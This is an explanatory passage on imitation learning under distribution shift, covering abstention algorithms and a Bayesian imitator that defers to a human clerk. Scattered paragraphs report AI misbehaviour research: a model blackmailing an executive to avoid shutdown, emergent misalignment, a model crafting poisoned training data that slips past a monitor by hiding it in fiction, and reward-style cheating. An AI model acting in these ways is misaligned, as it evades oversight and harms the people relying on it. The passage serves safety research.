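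The proof assumes realizability because it eliminates candidate policies and requires the clerk's true policy to be among those that remain. This assumption is more demanding when the environment changes. Suppose the clerk answers English letters from templates but answers letters from Brazil using personal knowledge of the country. A class of template-based policies may match the clerk perfectly on an English archive and contain nothing suitable once the company opens an office in São Paulo. Goel and colleagues therefore measure a candidate's mismatch as the larger of its probabilities of ever disagreeing with the demonstrator in the old and new environments. If the best template policy disagrees with the clerk in 30% of Brazilian negotiations, no amount of data will bring an imitator from this class below 30% there.

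### Shifts of limited size

Some guarantees survive a shift if no situation becomes too much more common. Let C now stand for the largest ratio between an input's probability in deployment and its probability in training. The imitator's error rate in deployment is the sum of the deployment probabilities of all inputs on which it errs. Each of these is at most C times the corresponding training probability, so

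error in deployment ≤ C × error in training.

An error rate of 10⁻⁶ per e-mail can therefore become 10⁻² if C = 10,000. If errors are independent, this increases the share of hundred-e-mail negotiations that contain an error from about 0.01% to about 63%.

To keep the deployment error at 10⁻⁶ despite such a shift, the company would need a training error of 10⁻¹⁰. To confirm that, it would have to test about 30 billion e-mails without finding an error, compared with three million to confirm 10⁻⁶.

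The ratio can also grow quickly over an episode. Suppose each e-mail is at most 10% more likely after the product launch than before it, given the correspondence so far. A negotiation with 100 e-mails can then be up to 1.1¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or nearly 14,000 times. A company that wants to bound the probability of a whole trajectory has to use this larger ratio.

Spencer and colleagues apply the same idea to shifts that the imitator causes by itself. Their C compares how often the imitator and the demonstrator visit each state. In terms of the recoverability μ, they show that

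regret ≤ min(HCμε, H²ε),

where ε is the error rate in the demonstrator's states. With H = 100, μ = 2, ε = 0.001 and C = 5, the bound is 1 unit instead of the 10 that H²ε gives. The improvement disappears once C reaches 50. Spencer and colleagues also propose a family of algorithms that use a simulator to find out where the imitator will go and correct the training loss accordingly. Under suitable assumptions, this removes C from the bound without further questions to the demonstrator.

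Neither result helps if the imitator reaches a state that the demonstrator never visits, because C is then infinite. If the learner's policy class also lacks the demonstrator's policy, Spencer and colleagues consider compounding errors inevitable in the worst case unless the demonstrator can step in. They found that in popular benchmarks the class did contain the demonstrator's policy, and plain behaviour cloning did very well. Good scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about harder cases.

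The main practical problem is that nobody knows C in advance. It depends on which input that becomes common in deployment is least represented in the archive, and the archive holds few or no examples of such inputs. A cap on C is therefore an assumption about the world. Some work on learners that ask a mentor for help makes the same assumption under the name "smooth adversary".

### No situations in common

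Now suppose that deployment and training share no situations. Every e-mail in the archive concerns the old product, every new e-mail concerns its replacement, and each can be answered with "yes" or "no". Two clerks could behave identically on the old e-mails but give opposite answers to a particular new one. Both would have produced the same archive, even if it were infinitely large, so the imitator must answer "yes" to the new e-mail with the same probability whichever clerk it is imitating. It is therefore wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. With ten possible replies instead of two, the same argument shows that the imitator is wrong at least 90% of the time for some clerk.

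Over an episode of H new e-mails, there is some clerk for whom the imitator gets at least H/2 wrong on average. If each wrong answer adds one unit of loss and the clerk's answers add none, the regret is at least H/2, and better training cannot lower this bound. Goel and colleagues conclude that a learner needs to be able to stop. Their example is a car that has learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard.

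This argument needs a policy class that contains both clerks. If the company knows that the clerk grants every refund below a fixed limit and refuses every larger one, then an archive with grants up to €40 and refusals from €60 determines how to handle a request for €500, although nobody has ever made one. The data alone could not determine this without the realizability assumption. The problem returns with a slightly richer class. Suppose the clerk grants only amounts within some interval, and the archive contains only refusals. The interval could then lie in any gap between the recorded amounts, and the new requests could all fall in that gap. Large neural networks can represent far more policies than this.

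A learner that must answer every input can have a high error rate even when the training and deployment distributions partially overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that deployment inputs can concentrate on a single error. If an imitator mishandles one e-mail in a million and a dishonest client discovers which one, that client can send it every day. The error rate on this client's mail is then 100%, which equals the density-ratio bound when C is one million. They built such a test for handwritten letters by finding examples that a classifier got wrong and repeating them many times. Inputs can also concentrate this way without an adversary. A system that learned to read lung scans before 2019 would later have received a sudden cluster of COVID-19 cases, a disease absent from its training data.

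### Language models and rare inputs

A language model's first training minimises the average log loss on human text, and an average is insensitive to inputs that hardly ever occur.

Suppose a certain kind of request appears in one document out of ten million, followed by a reply of 1,000 tokens. Model A gives each token of the human reply a probability of 50%. Model B gives each token 1%, and the models are otherwise identical. Model B's loss on an affected document is higher by 1,000 × ln 50, or about 3,900. But if documents average 1,000 tokens, this raises the average loss per token by only 0.0000004. A test on a million held-out documents would have a 90% chance of containing no such request, in which case the two models would get exactly the same score, although they would reply to the request quite differently.

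Users choose their own prompts, so a request that is rare on the web may be more common in use. If one prompt in a thousand is of this kind, such prompts are 10,000 times as common as in training. A hostile hypothesis, which predicts the demonstrator well until a wrong prediction serves some other end, could likewise go undetected if its errors fall on requests that are rare in training.

Anthropic's alignment training for Claude Opus 4 did not cover some of the situations the model later faced. In a fictional company where the model controlled the e-mail system and learned that an executive planned to shut it down, it resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil. The later alignment training, which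 used human feedback, consisted mostly of chats and did not include agentic tool use. Anthropic found that this had been sufficient for models that mainly chatted but not for agents. This later stage used reinforcement learning rather than imitation, but as with imitation, good conduct in the situations covered by training was a weak guarantee of good conduct in others.

### What better training data can add

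Better data can improve the demonstrator. If the company replaces every record in which the clerk overcharged a foreign client with a fair reply, the same theorem compares the imitator with a fairer clerk.

Better data can also widen coverage. If a curator adds examples of the rare request until it appears in one document out of 10,000, C for that request falls from 10,000 to 10. This works only for situations somebody thought of, and only if the examples show the right reply. Anticipating the situation and knowing the right reply are both easier for refunds than for tasks no person has done yet.

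Advocates of "safety pretraining" want developers to include many labelled examples of good and bad conduct in the text from which a model first learns, and then have the model generate only the good kind. They mainly argue by comparison with reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour is scored. If exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns a higher score than honest work, the model tends to learn to exploit it, and a rater good enough to prevent this becomes harder to build as models get smarter. Training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for finding such flaws. If 99% of the examples are good, roughly 99% of the behaviour should be good, at least on familiar inputs. The tools that filter the data need to work only on that data, not on whatever a clever model might devise to fool them. When failures appear, developers can look for the documents responsible, edit them and train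 again.

This is a serious argument for preferring one training method to another. It also fits the log-loss theorems, which guarantee a close match to the distribution that produced the data. Critics reply that the most valuable tasks are unfamiliar by definition. An AI that founds an innovative company has to do things nobody has tried, so no archive contains examples for it to imitate. Similarly, a filter trained to separate harmful plans from harmless ones may be given a plan unlike either. Critics also suspect that very capable systems will need reinforcement learning anyway, and that an agent that keeps learning will reinterpret its original values. Advocates agree that every learned model has trouble extrapolating, but they expect more capable models to do it better. They would also add examples of AI systems being cautious in unfamiliar situations to the training data.

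Having several models check each other is also meant to raise reliability well above 99%. If five models err independently on 1% of inputs, a majority of them is wrong only about once in 100,000. But models that learned from the same data are likely to err on the same inputs. If they all fail on the same 1%, the vote is wrong as often as a single model. Shared errors are most likely on inputs that the data did not cover, so voting helps least where the original guarantee doesn't apply.

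There is good evidence that training data affects behaviour beyond the situations it describes. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, examples of safe behaviour helped only a little. Data that gave admirable reasons for acting safely helped more. So did conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave principled advice, even though these conversations look nothing like the blackmail test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to counter ten measured failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten significantly, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark that the search had not used.

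Harmful effects can spread in the same way. Models that learned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several studies that produced it with harmless or semantically unrelated data. It is also hard to predict how far an effect will spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that learned 19th-century names for birds and then expressed 19th-century views about women. It also describes a version of Claude that Anthropic trained on the worst test environments it could find. This model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt presented the request as a graded task.

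Screening the data does not remove the risk. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment shows that a data set can pass a realistic screen and still produce a misaligned model. It does not show how often ordinary data would do this, because the setup deliberately favoured the attacker, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences.

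## Can an imitator learn when to stop in a changed environment?

If the clerk grants refunds only for amounts within some interval, an archive of only refusals does not show where that interval lies. An imitator that may decline to decide a request can avoid guessing, but it is useless if it declines them all, so it needs a rule for which requests to decline.

### Declining single requests

Goldwasser and colleagues studied such rules for learners that give yes-or-no answers. The learner has labelled examples from a training distribution P (old requests with the clerk's decisions) and unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q (new requests without decisions). It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. In PQ learning, the following must hold with high probability:

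(share of P that the learner rejects) + (share of Q that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε.

P and Q can differ in any way, as long as the right answer to each input stays the same.

The definition limits rejections on P because no limit on Q is possible in general. If every new request concerns an unfamiliar product, the learner may have to reject them all. But the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, so a small shift causes few extra rejections.

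Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the archive.
2. Among the candidates that agree with h on every archived request, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new requests that are still accepted.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the new requests, reject every input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on the inputs that remain.

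In the interval example, h could be "refuse everything". Suppose there are 1,000 new requests, 300 of them ask for between €210 and €215, and the archive contains no amounts in that range. A candidate that grants exactly these amounts fits the archive as well as h does. With ε = 5%, Rejectron rejects the whole range, then stops if no other gap in the archive holds more than 20 new requests. The clerk's real interval is then either in the rejected range, where the learner gives no answers, or in a gap that holds at most 2% of the new requests.

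The general proof is similar. The clerk's true rule is one of the candidates and agrees with h on the archive. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the new requests, step 2 would find at least that much disagreement, so the algorithm would not stop. Each round rejects more than ε of the new requests, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Because Rejectron never rejects an archived request, it will rarely reject future requests that resemble the archive.

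The amount of data required depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For intervals, d = 2. With n examples of each kind, the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q are both of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. With a million examples of each kind, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that intervals give at most 1.5% rejections and 3.1% errors. Without a shift, the error would be much smaller, of order d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the square root in general, even with unlimited unlabelled test data.

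Rejectron's guarantee depends on the learner seeing the new requests before deciding which to decline. It holds even against an adversary who knows h and chooses the requests accordingly, because the algorithm picks the rejected region afterwards. SelectiveNet, an existing method, decides what to reject without looking at the test data. For that reason, it had an error rate of 77% in the handwriting test that repeated a classifier's own mistakes, though its error rate was 0.8% on a test that mixed unfamiliar capital letters with familiar lower-case ones. A simple method related to Rejectron trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejects whatever clearly belongs to the test set. It did well on both tests.

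The guarantee weakens if no candidate matches the clerk exactly. If the best candidate is wrong on a share η of requests in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the rejection and error rates are both below √(η/8). With η = 1%, this floor is 3.5%.

### From single requests to whole negotiations

Goel and colleagues extend this idea to imitators that act over many steps. The learner receives m demonstrations with actions from the training environment. It also receives n trajectories of the same demonstrator in the test environment, which show the situations but not the actions. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows what human drivers encountered but not how they steered. For the e-mail imitator, the clerk could work for a while in the new São Paulo office while the company keeps the clients' messages but, for privacy reasons, not the replies.

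The learner outputs a policy and a stopping rule, which have to meet two requirements:

- **Completeness:** if the imitator works in the training environment, it rarely stops before the end of an episode.
- **Soundness:** in the test environment, its stopped regret is low. This is the imitator's expected cost up to the moment it stops, minus the clerk's expected cost under the same stopping rule.

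Running Rejectron separately at each of the H steps would meet both requirements, but the small chances of an error or an unnecessary stop would add up over the episode. The number of trajectories needed would therefore grow with H², a factor of 10,000 for a negotiation with 100 e-mails.

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by judging whole negotiations. For a deterministic clerk, it works as follows:

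1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded replies in the archive.
2. Choose any one of these as the base policy, which will write the replies.
3. Use the trajectories from the test environment to choose a small set of other surviving policies as validators.
4. In deployment, compare the base policy's reply with each validator's reply before sending it. Stop at the first disagreement.

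Under realizability, the clerk's true policy survives step 1. If it were among the validators, the imitator would always stop before sending a reply that the clerk would not have sent. But nobody knows which survivor is the true policy. The company could make every survivor a validator, but for almost any new e-mail, even an ordinary one, a large policy class usually contains some survivor that would not produce the imitator's reply. The imitator would then stop constantly in the old environment too.

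A few validators can be enough because the imitator only has to stop in time. Any validator prevents the error if it objects no later than the e-mail at which the clerk's policy would have objected.

### Why about 1/ρ validators suffice

Suppose three policies other than the base policy survive, and the company has three negotiations from São Paulo. The table shows the e-mail at which each policy first disagrees with the base policy. The company can find these e-mails without the clerk's replies, because it only has to compare the policies with each other.

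| Negotiation | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

If the company uses only A as a validator and the clerk's policy is C, the imitator stops too late in negotiations 2 and 3. With B as the validator, it would stop too late only in negotiation 3, but if the clerk's policy is A, using B makes it late in negotiations 1 and 3. Any single fixed validator leaves the imitator late in two of the three negotiations for some possible clerk. If the company picks the validator at random, the imitator is late one time in three on average, whichever policy the clerk has. With two independent random picks, the average falls to 5/27, or about 19%.

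The general argument models the choice as a game in which a challenger picks one surviving policy to stand in for the clerk and the company picks K validators. The challenger's score is the share of test trajectories on which every validator objects later than the challenger's policy does.

Suppose first that the company knows the probability that the challenger picks each policy. It can then draw its K validators independently from the same distribution. On any given trajectory, each of the K + 1 drawn policies is equally likely to object before all the others. At most one of them can, so the chance that the challenger's policy does is at most 1/(K + 1).

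The company does not actually know the challenger's probabilities, so Goel and colleagues use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the company can hold the score to 1/(K + 1) against any strategy it knows in advance, then a single random way of choosing validators does so against every strategy. To stop late on at most a share ρ of the test trajectories, the company therefore needs about 1/ρ validators. For ρ = 1%, that is about 100, regardless of how many policies survive or how long the negotiations are.

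This guarantee holds on average over random draws, so a single draw could be worse. The algorithm therefore makes several draws and uses all the resulting validators together. If each draw has at most a 1/2 chance of being twice as bad as the average, the probability that nine draws are all that bad is at most 1/512.

### How much data the deterministic version needs

More validators reduce late stops but cause more unnecessary ones. With K validators, the share of late stops is about 1/K. The unnecessary stops can be bounded with the elimination argument for behaviour cloning. There are at most |Π|^(K+1) ways to choose a base policy and K validators, and the chosen combination never stopped on any of the m archived negotiations. Its stopping rate in the old environment is therefore at most about K ln|Π|/m. The two rates balance when K is about √(m/ln|Π|), which makes both of them about

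√(ln|Π|/m).

Stopping in time adds no cost, and stopping late adds at most C, the largest possible cost of an episode, so the regret is at most C times the probability of a late stop. Like ρ in the proof for behaviour cloning, this probability doesn't depend on who is writing, so the company can estimate it from the clerk's trajectories.

When m = n, both the stopping rate and the regret divided by C are of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. As with the log-loss bounds for an unchanged environment, the horizon affects these bounds only through C and the size of the policy class. The lower bound for PQ learning implies that the √(log|Π|/n) rate is the best possible.

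The guarantees are much weaker than those for an unchanged environment. With a million candidates, C = 100, 99% confidence and 10,000 trajectories of each kind, the theorem guarantees that the imitator stops in at most 20% of ordinary negotiations and has a regret of at most 81 units, compared with 0.18 units without a shift. With a million trajectories of each kind, the bounds fall to 1.8% and 7.7 units.

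The bound is even weaker for rare disasters. The imitator's probability of leaking the client database is at most the clerk's probability of leaking it plus the probability of a late stop. Reducing the probability of a late stop to one in a million would take about six quadrillion trajectories of each kind.

### Demonstrators who vary their replies

If the clerk chooses at random, two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. In this case, SeqRejectron uses the maximum-likelihood policy as its base policy and keeps all candidates whose log loss on the archive is nearly as low. In deployment, it keeps a running total of the squared Hellinger distance between the base policy and each validator, and stops when any total exceeds a threshold θ.

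For example, if the base policy grants borderline refunds with probability 10% and a validator grants them with probability 20%, each such request adds about 0.010. With θ = 0.1, the imitator stops at the tenth request. A higher threshold makes it stop less often but lets it deviate further from the clerk before it stops.

The guarantee now improves very slowly with more data. The stopping rate and the regret divided by C are at most of the order of the larger of

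(log²|Π|/m)^(1/5) and (log²|Π|/n)^(1/4).

Halving the bound takes 32 times as many labelled demonstrations and 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. If there are a million candidates and we ignore constants, reducing the bound to 1% would take about 1.9 trillion demonstrations.

Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Goel and colleagues prove that reaching a tolerance ε can require on the order of log|Π|/ε³ labelled examples, even if the imitator makes only one decision. (The proof assumes that the learner's base policy must come from the given class.)

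To see why, take ε = 1% and suppose there are 100 kinds of request that together make up 2% of the archive but all of the new mail. For each kind, the clerk grants either 54% or 46% of requests, and an answer that goes against the clerk's leaning incurs a loss of one unit. The imitator may stop on only 1% of the old mail, so it has to answer at least half of these requests. If it guesses the leanings, its regret is about 0.02 units per request, which is twice the tolerance. Learning a leaning takes several hundred examples, and each kind makes up only 0.02% of the archive, so the archive has to contain around three million requests.

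The algorithm may need on the order of 1/ε⁵ demonstrations, which is more than this lower bound. Nobody has shown which figure is closer to the minimum number needed.

### When the clerk takes over

Stopped regret ignores everything that happens after the imitator stops, including the consequences of what it did earlier. Suppose the imitator promises a client an impossible delivery date in its tenth e-mail and stops at the eleventh. If the client finds out at the thirtieth and gets angry, stopped regret does not include that anger.

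Goel and colleagues therefore also consider switched regret, where the clerk takes over when the imitator stops and the comparison covers the whole negotiation. If the imitator's promise has caused harm that the clerk cannot repair, the comparison includes that harm.

The earlier argument also covers this version if the clerk is deterministic. If the imitator stops before its first disagreement with the clerk, the whole negotiation goes as it would have with the clerk in charge. If the clerk is stochastic, the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole negotiations equals the distance accumulated by the time the imitator stopped, because the same person acts in both cases afterwards.

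When the clerk's random choices hardly affect the total cost, the proven rates are faster for switched regret, even though it is the more demanding standard. The exponents improve from 1/5 and 1/4 to 1/3 and 1/2. This probably reflects the available proofs more than the problem itself. The faster rates rely on a measure of how much the clerk's choices affect costs, and it is not clear how to use that measure when the comparison ends at a stopping time that the learner chose.

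### When no candidate matches the clerk

Let Δ be the best candidate's mismatch with the clerk in whichever of the two environments that mismatch is larger. If Δ is above zero, step 1 may eliminate every policy. The modified algorithm for deterministic policies allows validators to disagree with the archive but penalises them for it. It also uses only one draw of validators, because combining several would multiply the errors due to the mismatch.

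After the environment changes, even a good validator may wrongly object in a fraction Δ of ordinary negotiations. With K validators, these objections can add KΔ to the stopping rate, while late stops still occur at a rate of about 1/K. The best compromise is K = 1/√Δ, which makes both the added stops and the late stops occur at a rate of order √Δ, even with unlimited data.

With Δ = 1% and ten validators, the theorem limits stopping to 21% of ordinary negotiations and regret to 21% of C. With Δ = 0.01% and a hundred validators, both bounds are about 2%. For template policies that disagree with the clerk in 30% of Brazilian negotiations, no choice of settings brings both bounds below 100%.

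The table summarises the rates, where L = log|Π| and constants and minor logarithmic factors are omitted. Each bound is of the order of the largest entry in its row.

| Case | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic clerk | (L/m)^(1/2) | (L/n)^(1/2) | None |
| Stochastic clerk, stopped regret | (L²/m)^(1/5) | (L²/n)^(1/4) | None |
| Stochastic clerk, switched regret, choices hardly affect cost | (L²/m)^(1/3) | (L²/n)^(1/2) | None |
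| Deterministic clerk outside the class | (L/m)^(1/5) | (L/n)^(1/3) | √Δ |

The method also works if different people produced the two sets of trajectories, for example when one driver supplies the demonstrations and many others supply the dashcam footage. Δ then measures how well a single candidate can match both the first driver in the old environment and the other drivers in the new one.

### How far the guarantee reaches

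The theorem allows the difference between the environments to be arbitrarily large, but it doesn't cover every future change, because SeqRejectron needs trajectories from the new environment and the clerk has to produce them. This is realistic for a new city that already has plenty of human drivers, but not for an emergency that has never happened or a task that no person has done. The trajectories must also be independent draws from the environment where the imitator will work, so the guarantee no longer applies if the refund law changes after they are collected.

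For single answers, Goldwasser and colleagues show how a company can prepare for several possible environments at once by mixing unlabelled examples from all of them with examples from the training distribution. With k new environments, the tolerance must be divided by k + 1, so preparing for nine takes about 100 times as much data as the same method would need without the division. The method still requires someone to list the environments and collect examples from each.

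The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the imitator stops in the new environment. For a deterministic clerk, the stopping rate there is at most the sum of three terms: the rate in the old environment, the probability of a late stop, and the total variation distance between the situations the clerk meets in the two environments. This distance is measured over whole episodes, so if each e-mail's distribution shifts independently by 0.01, it can reach 0.63 over 100 e-mails. The imitator could then stop in most negotiations without violating any bound.

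Frequent stops can also cause harm. If the archive covers mostly domestic clients, foreign clients may have to wait for a human much more often. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against abstaining in such cases and consider it better to collect more representative data, even at greater expense.

Choosing the validators also poses a computational problem. For deterministic policies, it reduces to multiple-instance learning, in which the learner must find a policy that disagrees with the base policy at least once in each of many groups of situations. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that practical solvers may not exist. The step-by-step version can use more standard tools, but it brings back the dependence on the horizon. For stochastic policies, no efficient method is known, and most large neural imitators, including language models, are stochastic.

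Their experiment therefore used a simpler procedure. They trained an imitator to land a simulated spacecraft in calm air, then tested it with wind and a stronger initial push. From 30 demonstrations they built a pool of policies that roughly fitted the data, then picked three validators that disagreed strongly with the base policy on 30 unlabelled trajectories from the windy environment. Over 20 trials with a suitable threshold, the imitator almost never handed over control in calm air but did so much more often in the wind, where handovers improved performance. This is encouraging evidence that disagreement between plausible policies can reveal a changed environment. But the theorem does not cover this way of choosing validators, and 30 trajectories are far too few for its bounds to be informative.

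### Carrying on under a bounded shift

A drone in strong wind cannot simply stop, and there may be no pilot ready to take over. In such cases, distributionally robust control keeps the system close to the demonstrator's path for every disturbance up to a certain size.

Gahlawat and colleagues' method has two layers. The upper layer learns to match both the demonstrator's actions and how those actions change with the situation, so that small errors are less likely to grow. The lower layer continually compares the system's movement with a prediction and corrects for the difference. Together, the layers guarantee a bound, known before deployment, on the expected distance between the system's path and the demonstrator's.

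This proof requires known limits on how far the real dynamics can differ from the model. It also assumes that the modelled system is stable under the demonstrator's control, so that nearby paths converge at a known rate. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, also use the limit in training. Their imitator learns to match the demonstrator under the worst distribution of states within a fixed radius of the demonstrated path. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They add a penalty for entering unsafe regions and test the method on a simulated drone.

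The demonstrations don't show what the demonstrator would do away from the recorded path, so Aboudonia and Hovakimyan extrapolate from the actions on the path and their rates of change. This is reasonable when a gust pushes a drone half a metre sideways. But when an e-mail is about a product that didn't exist when the clerk wrote the archive, there is no comparable radius to choose and no nearby reply to extrapolate from.

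## How does a Bayesian imitator decide when to ask for help?

SeqRejectron needs a record of the clerk working in the new environment. If nobody can collect one beforehand, the company can keep the clerk on call and let the imitator continue learning after deployment. Cohen and colleagues designed their imitator for this arrangement. It has no separate training phase and works through a single trajectory that never restarts. At each step, it either replies itself or defers to the clerk, who writes the reply.

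### The algorithm

The imitator starts with a list of models of the clerk, each of which is a policy the clerk might be following. The list can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that the models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each model has a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, the list could contain every computer program that computes a policy, with the weight halving for each extra bit of program length. The algorithm assumes realizability, which means that the clerk's true policy is on the list.

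For each incoming e-mail, the imitator does the following:

1. It calculates the posterior weight of every model. This is the prior weight multiplied by the probabilities that the model gave to all the replies the clerk has written so far, rescaled so that the weights again add up to 1.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and selects a top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
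3. For each possible reply, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that reply, and sends the reply with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the query probability, with which the imitator asks the clerk to reply instead. The clerk's reply then counts as evidence in step 1.

If the clerk's true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives a reply is at most the clerk's own. The imitator is therefore never more likely than the clerk to send a given reply by itself, and the theorems about unlikely events rely on this.

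### A worked example

Suppose a client requests a borderline refund, and three models of the clerk remain. The last column shows the share to compare with α, which is each model's weight divided by the total weight of that model and those above it.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of granting | Probability of denying | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
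| 2 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

With α = 0.05, the top set contains models 1 and 2. The lowest probability that either model assigns is 0.7 for granting and 0.1 for denying, so the imitator asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.2.

With α = 0.005, the top set also includes model 3, which has only 1% of the weight. This lowers the minimum probability for granting to 0.05 and raises the query probability to 0.85.

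If the clerk then grants the refund, model 3's weight falls sharply because it gave this reply a probability of only 5%. The new weights are about 0.664, 0.336 and 0.0006. Model 3 drops out of the top set, and the query probability for the next such request returns to 0.2.

If the clerk denies the refund, the weights become about 0.32, 0.63 and 0.051. Model 3 stays in the top set with α = 0.005 and would also enter it with α = 0.05, so the top set can grow as well as shrink.

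When the top set contains two models, the query probability equals the total variation distance between their predictions. The query probability measures disagreement between models, not how unpredictable the clerk is. If every top model gives a 50% chance of a refund, the imitator doesn't ask for help. It grants each request with 50% probability, as the clerk would.

The imitator can handle a product launch in the same way. Suppose two models have equal weight and agree on every e-mail about the old product, but give opposite answers to the first question about the new one. For that question, the lowest probability that either model gives each reply is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask, and the clerk's answer eliminates one of the models.

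### Why the imitator learns only from the clerk

The imitator's own replies do not change the weights, even though the imitator eventually writes most of the correspondence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains what goes wrong if a program treats its own actions as evidence about the person it imitates.

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so anyone watching can infer where the prize is. A program that imitates the expert without this knowledge has to pick a box at random. If it then updates on its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that its box contains the prize, although the true chance is one half. They avoid this error by treating the program's actions as interventions, which carry no information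 about what the expert knew.

The same error would be dangerous in the refund example. With α = 0.005, the imitator grants the refund by itself with probability 5%. If it then updated on its own reply, model 3 would drop out of the top set and the query probability would fall from 0.85 to 0.2, even though the clerk had provided no new information.

The clients' reactions change the situation in which the models predict the clerk's next reply, but they don't change the weights either, because the models describe only the clerk.

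### Why one mismatch does not eliminate a model

In the simplest proof for behaviour cloning, the imitator discards a candidate model after one mismatch, which works only if the clerk is deterministic. If the clerk grants 90% of borderline requests and denies the rest, even the true model's most likely reply will sometimes differ from the clerk's. An imitator that discarded every model after such a mismatch would lose the true model within ten borderline requests with probability 65%, and within fifty with probability over 99%.

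The Bayesian imitator lowers a model's weight after a poor prediction, but the model can regain weight if later replies fit it better. A model's weight falls to zero only if the model gave the clerk's reply a probability of zero.

Random choices also make it harder to say when the questions will end. Cohen presented the algorithm in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the discussion below it includes a scheme for deterministic models that discards those with very low prior weight at the start. After a while, every question eliminates at least one remaining model, so the questions must run out. Cohen was less confident that such arguments extend easily to stochastic models. Two deterministic models either agree or disagree completely in a given situation, but the disagreement between stochastic models can shrink towards zero without reaching it. Probabilities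 that shrink in this way can still have an infinite sum, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. Accordingly, the theorem that limits the imitator's questions shows that they become increasingly rare but does not rule out infinitely many.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

The standard Bayesian prediction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by their posterior weights. In the refund example, this gives about 0.81 for granting and 0.19 for denying. These add up to 1, so an imitator that acts on the average never asks for help.

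The average can be an excellent prediction and still be unsafe to act on. Suppose a stranger asks for the client database. Models 1 and 2 give sending it a probability of zero, while model 3, which is 99% likely to be wrong, gives it 95%. The weighted average is about 1%, so an imitator that acted on it would leak the database in about one such case in a hundred. An imitator that acted on the minimum would not send it, because the minimum is zero.

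An average can also hide the correct model's prediction of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare averaging to a vote in a committee whose members all have theories that fit the evidence. The member with the correct theory may predict harm but be outvoted. The paper uses the same top set to estimate an action's risk, but takes the highest probability of harm given by any theory in that set.

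The small probabilities in a Bayesian average matter more when another program can exploit them. Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning and try to keep it safe by limiting its KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this limit is weak if the base model is a Bayesian average. In unfamiliar situations, the average has to leave some probability for actions the demonstrator would never take, and reinforcement learning can train the model to choose them.

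In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and reinforcement learning trained a teacher to elicit responses with positive sentiment. The teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. With the larger of two limits, the teacher often said nothing, because an empty response from the student still received a neutral score. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better in 89% of comparisons. Mixtral isn't an explicitly Bayesian imitator, so this is only indirect evidence for the theory, but it shows how little divergence a program needs to switch to simple behaviour that is very unlike a human's.

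Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the minimum rule for the base model instead. If the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set and gives an action zero probability, so does the minimum, and the KL limit then rules that action out. They have not tested this, because nobody has found a practical way to compute such a base model.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a family of methods for combining several AI models when some of them may be malicious. The strictest version uses the same rule: it gives each output the lowest probability that any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir tested a less strict version on three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Their method produced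 none for 30 prompts, although it abstained on 37% of them at its most cautious setting.

Their method uses fixed models, so in its strictest version a single bad model can block every output. The Bayesian imitator can overcome this problem because each answer from the clerk reduces the weight of any model whose prediction differs from the others and is wrong.

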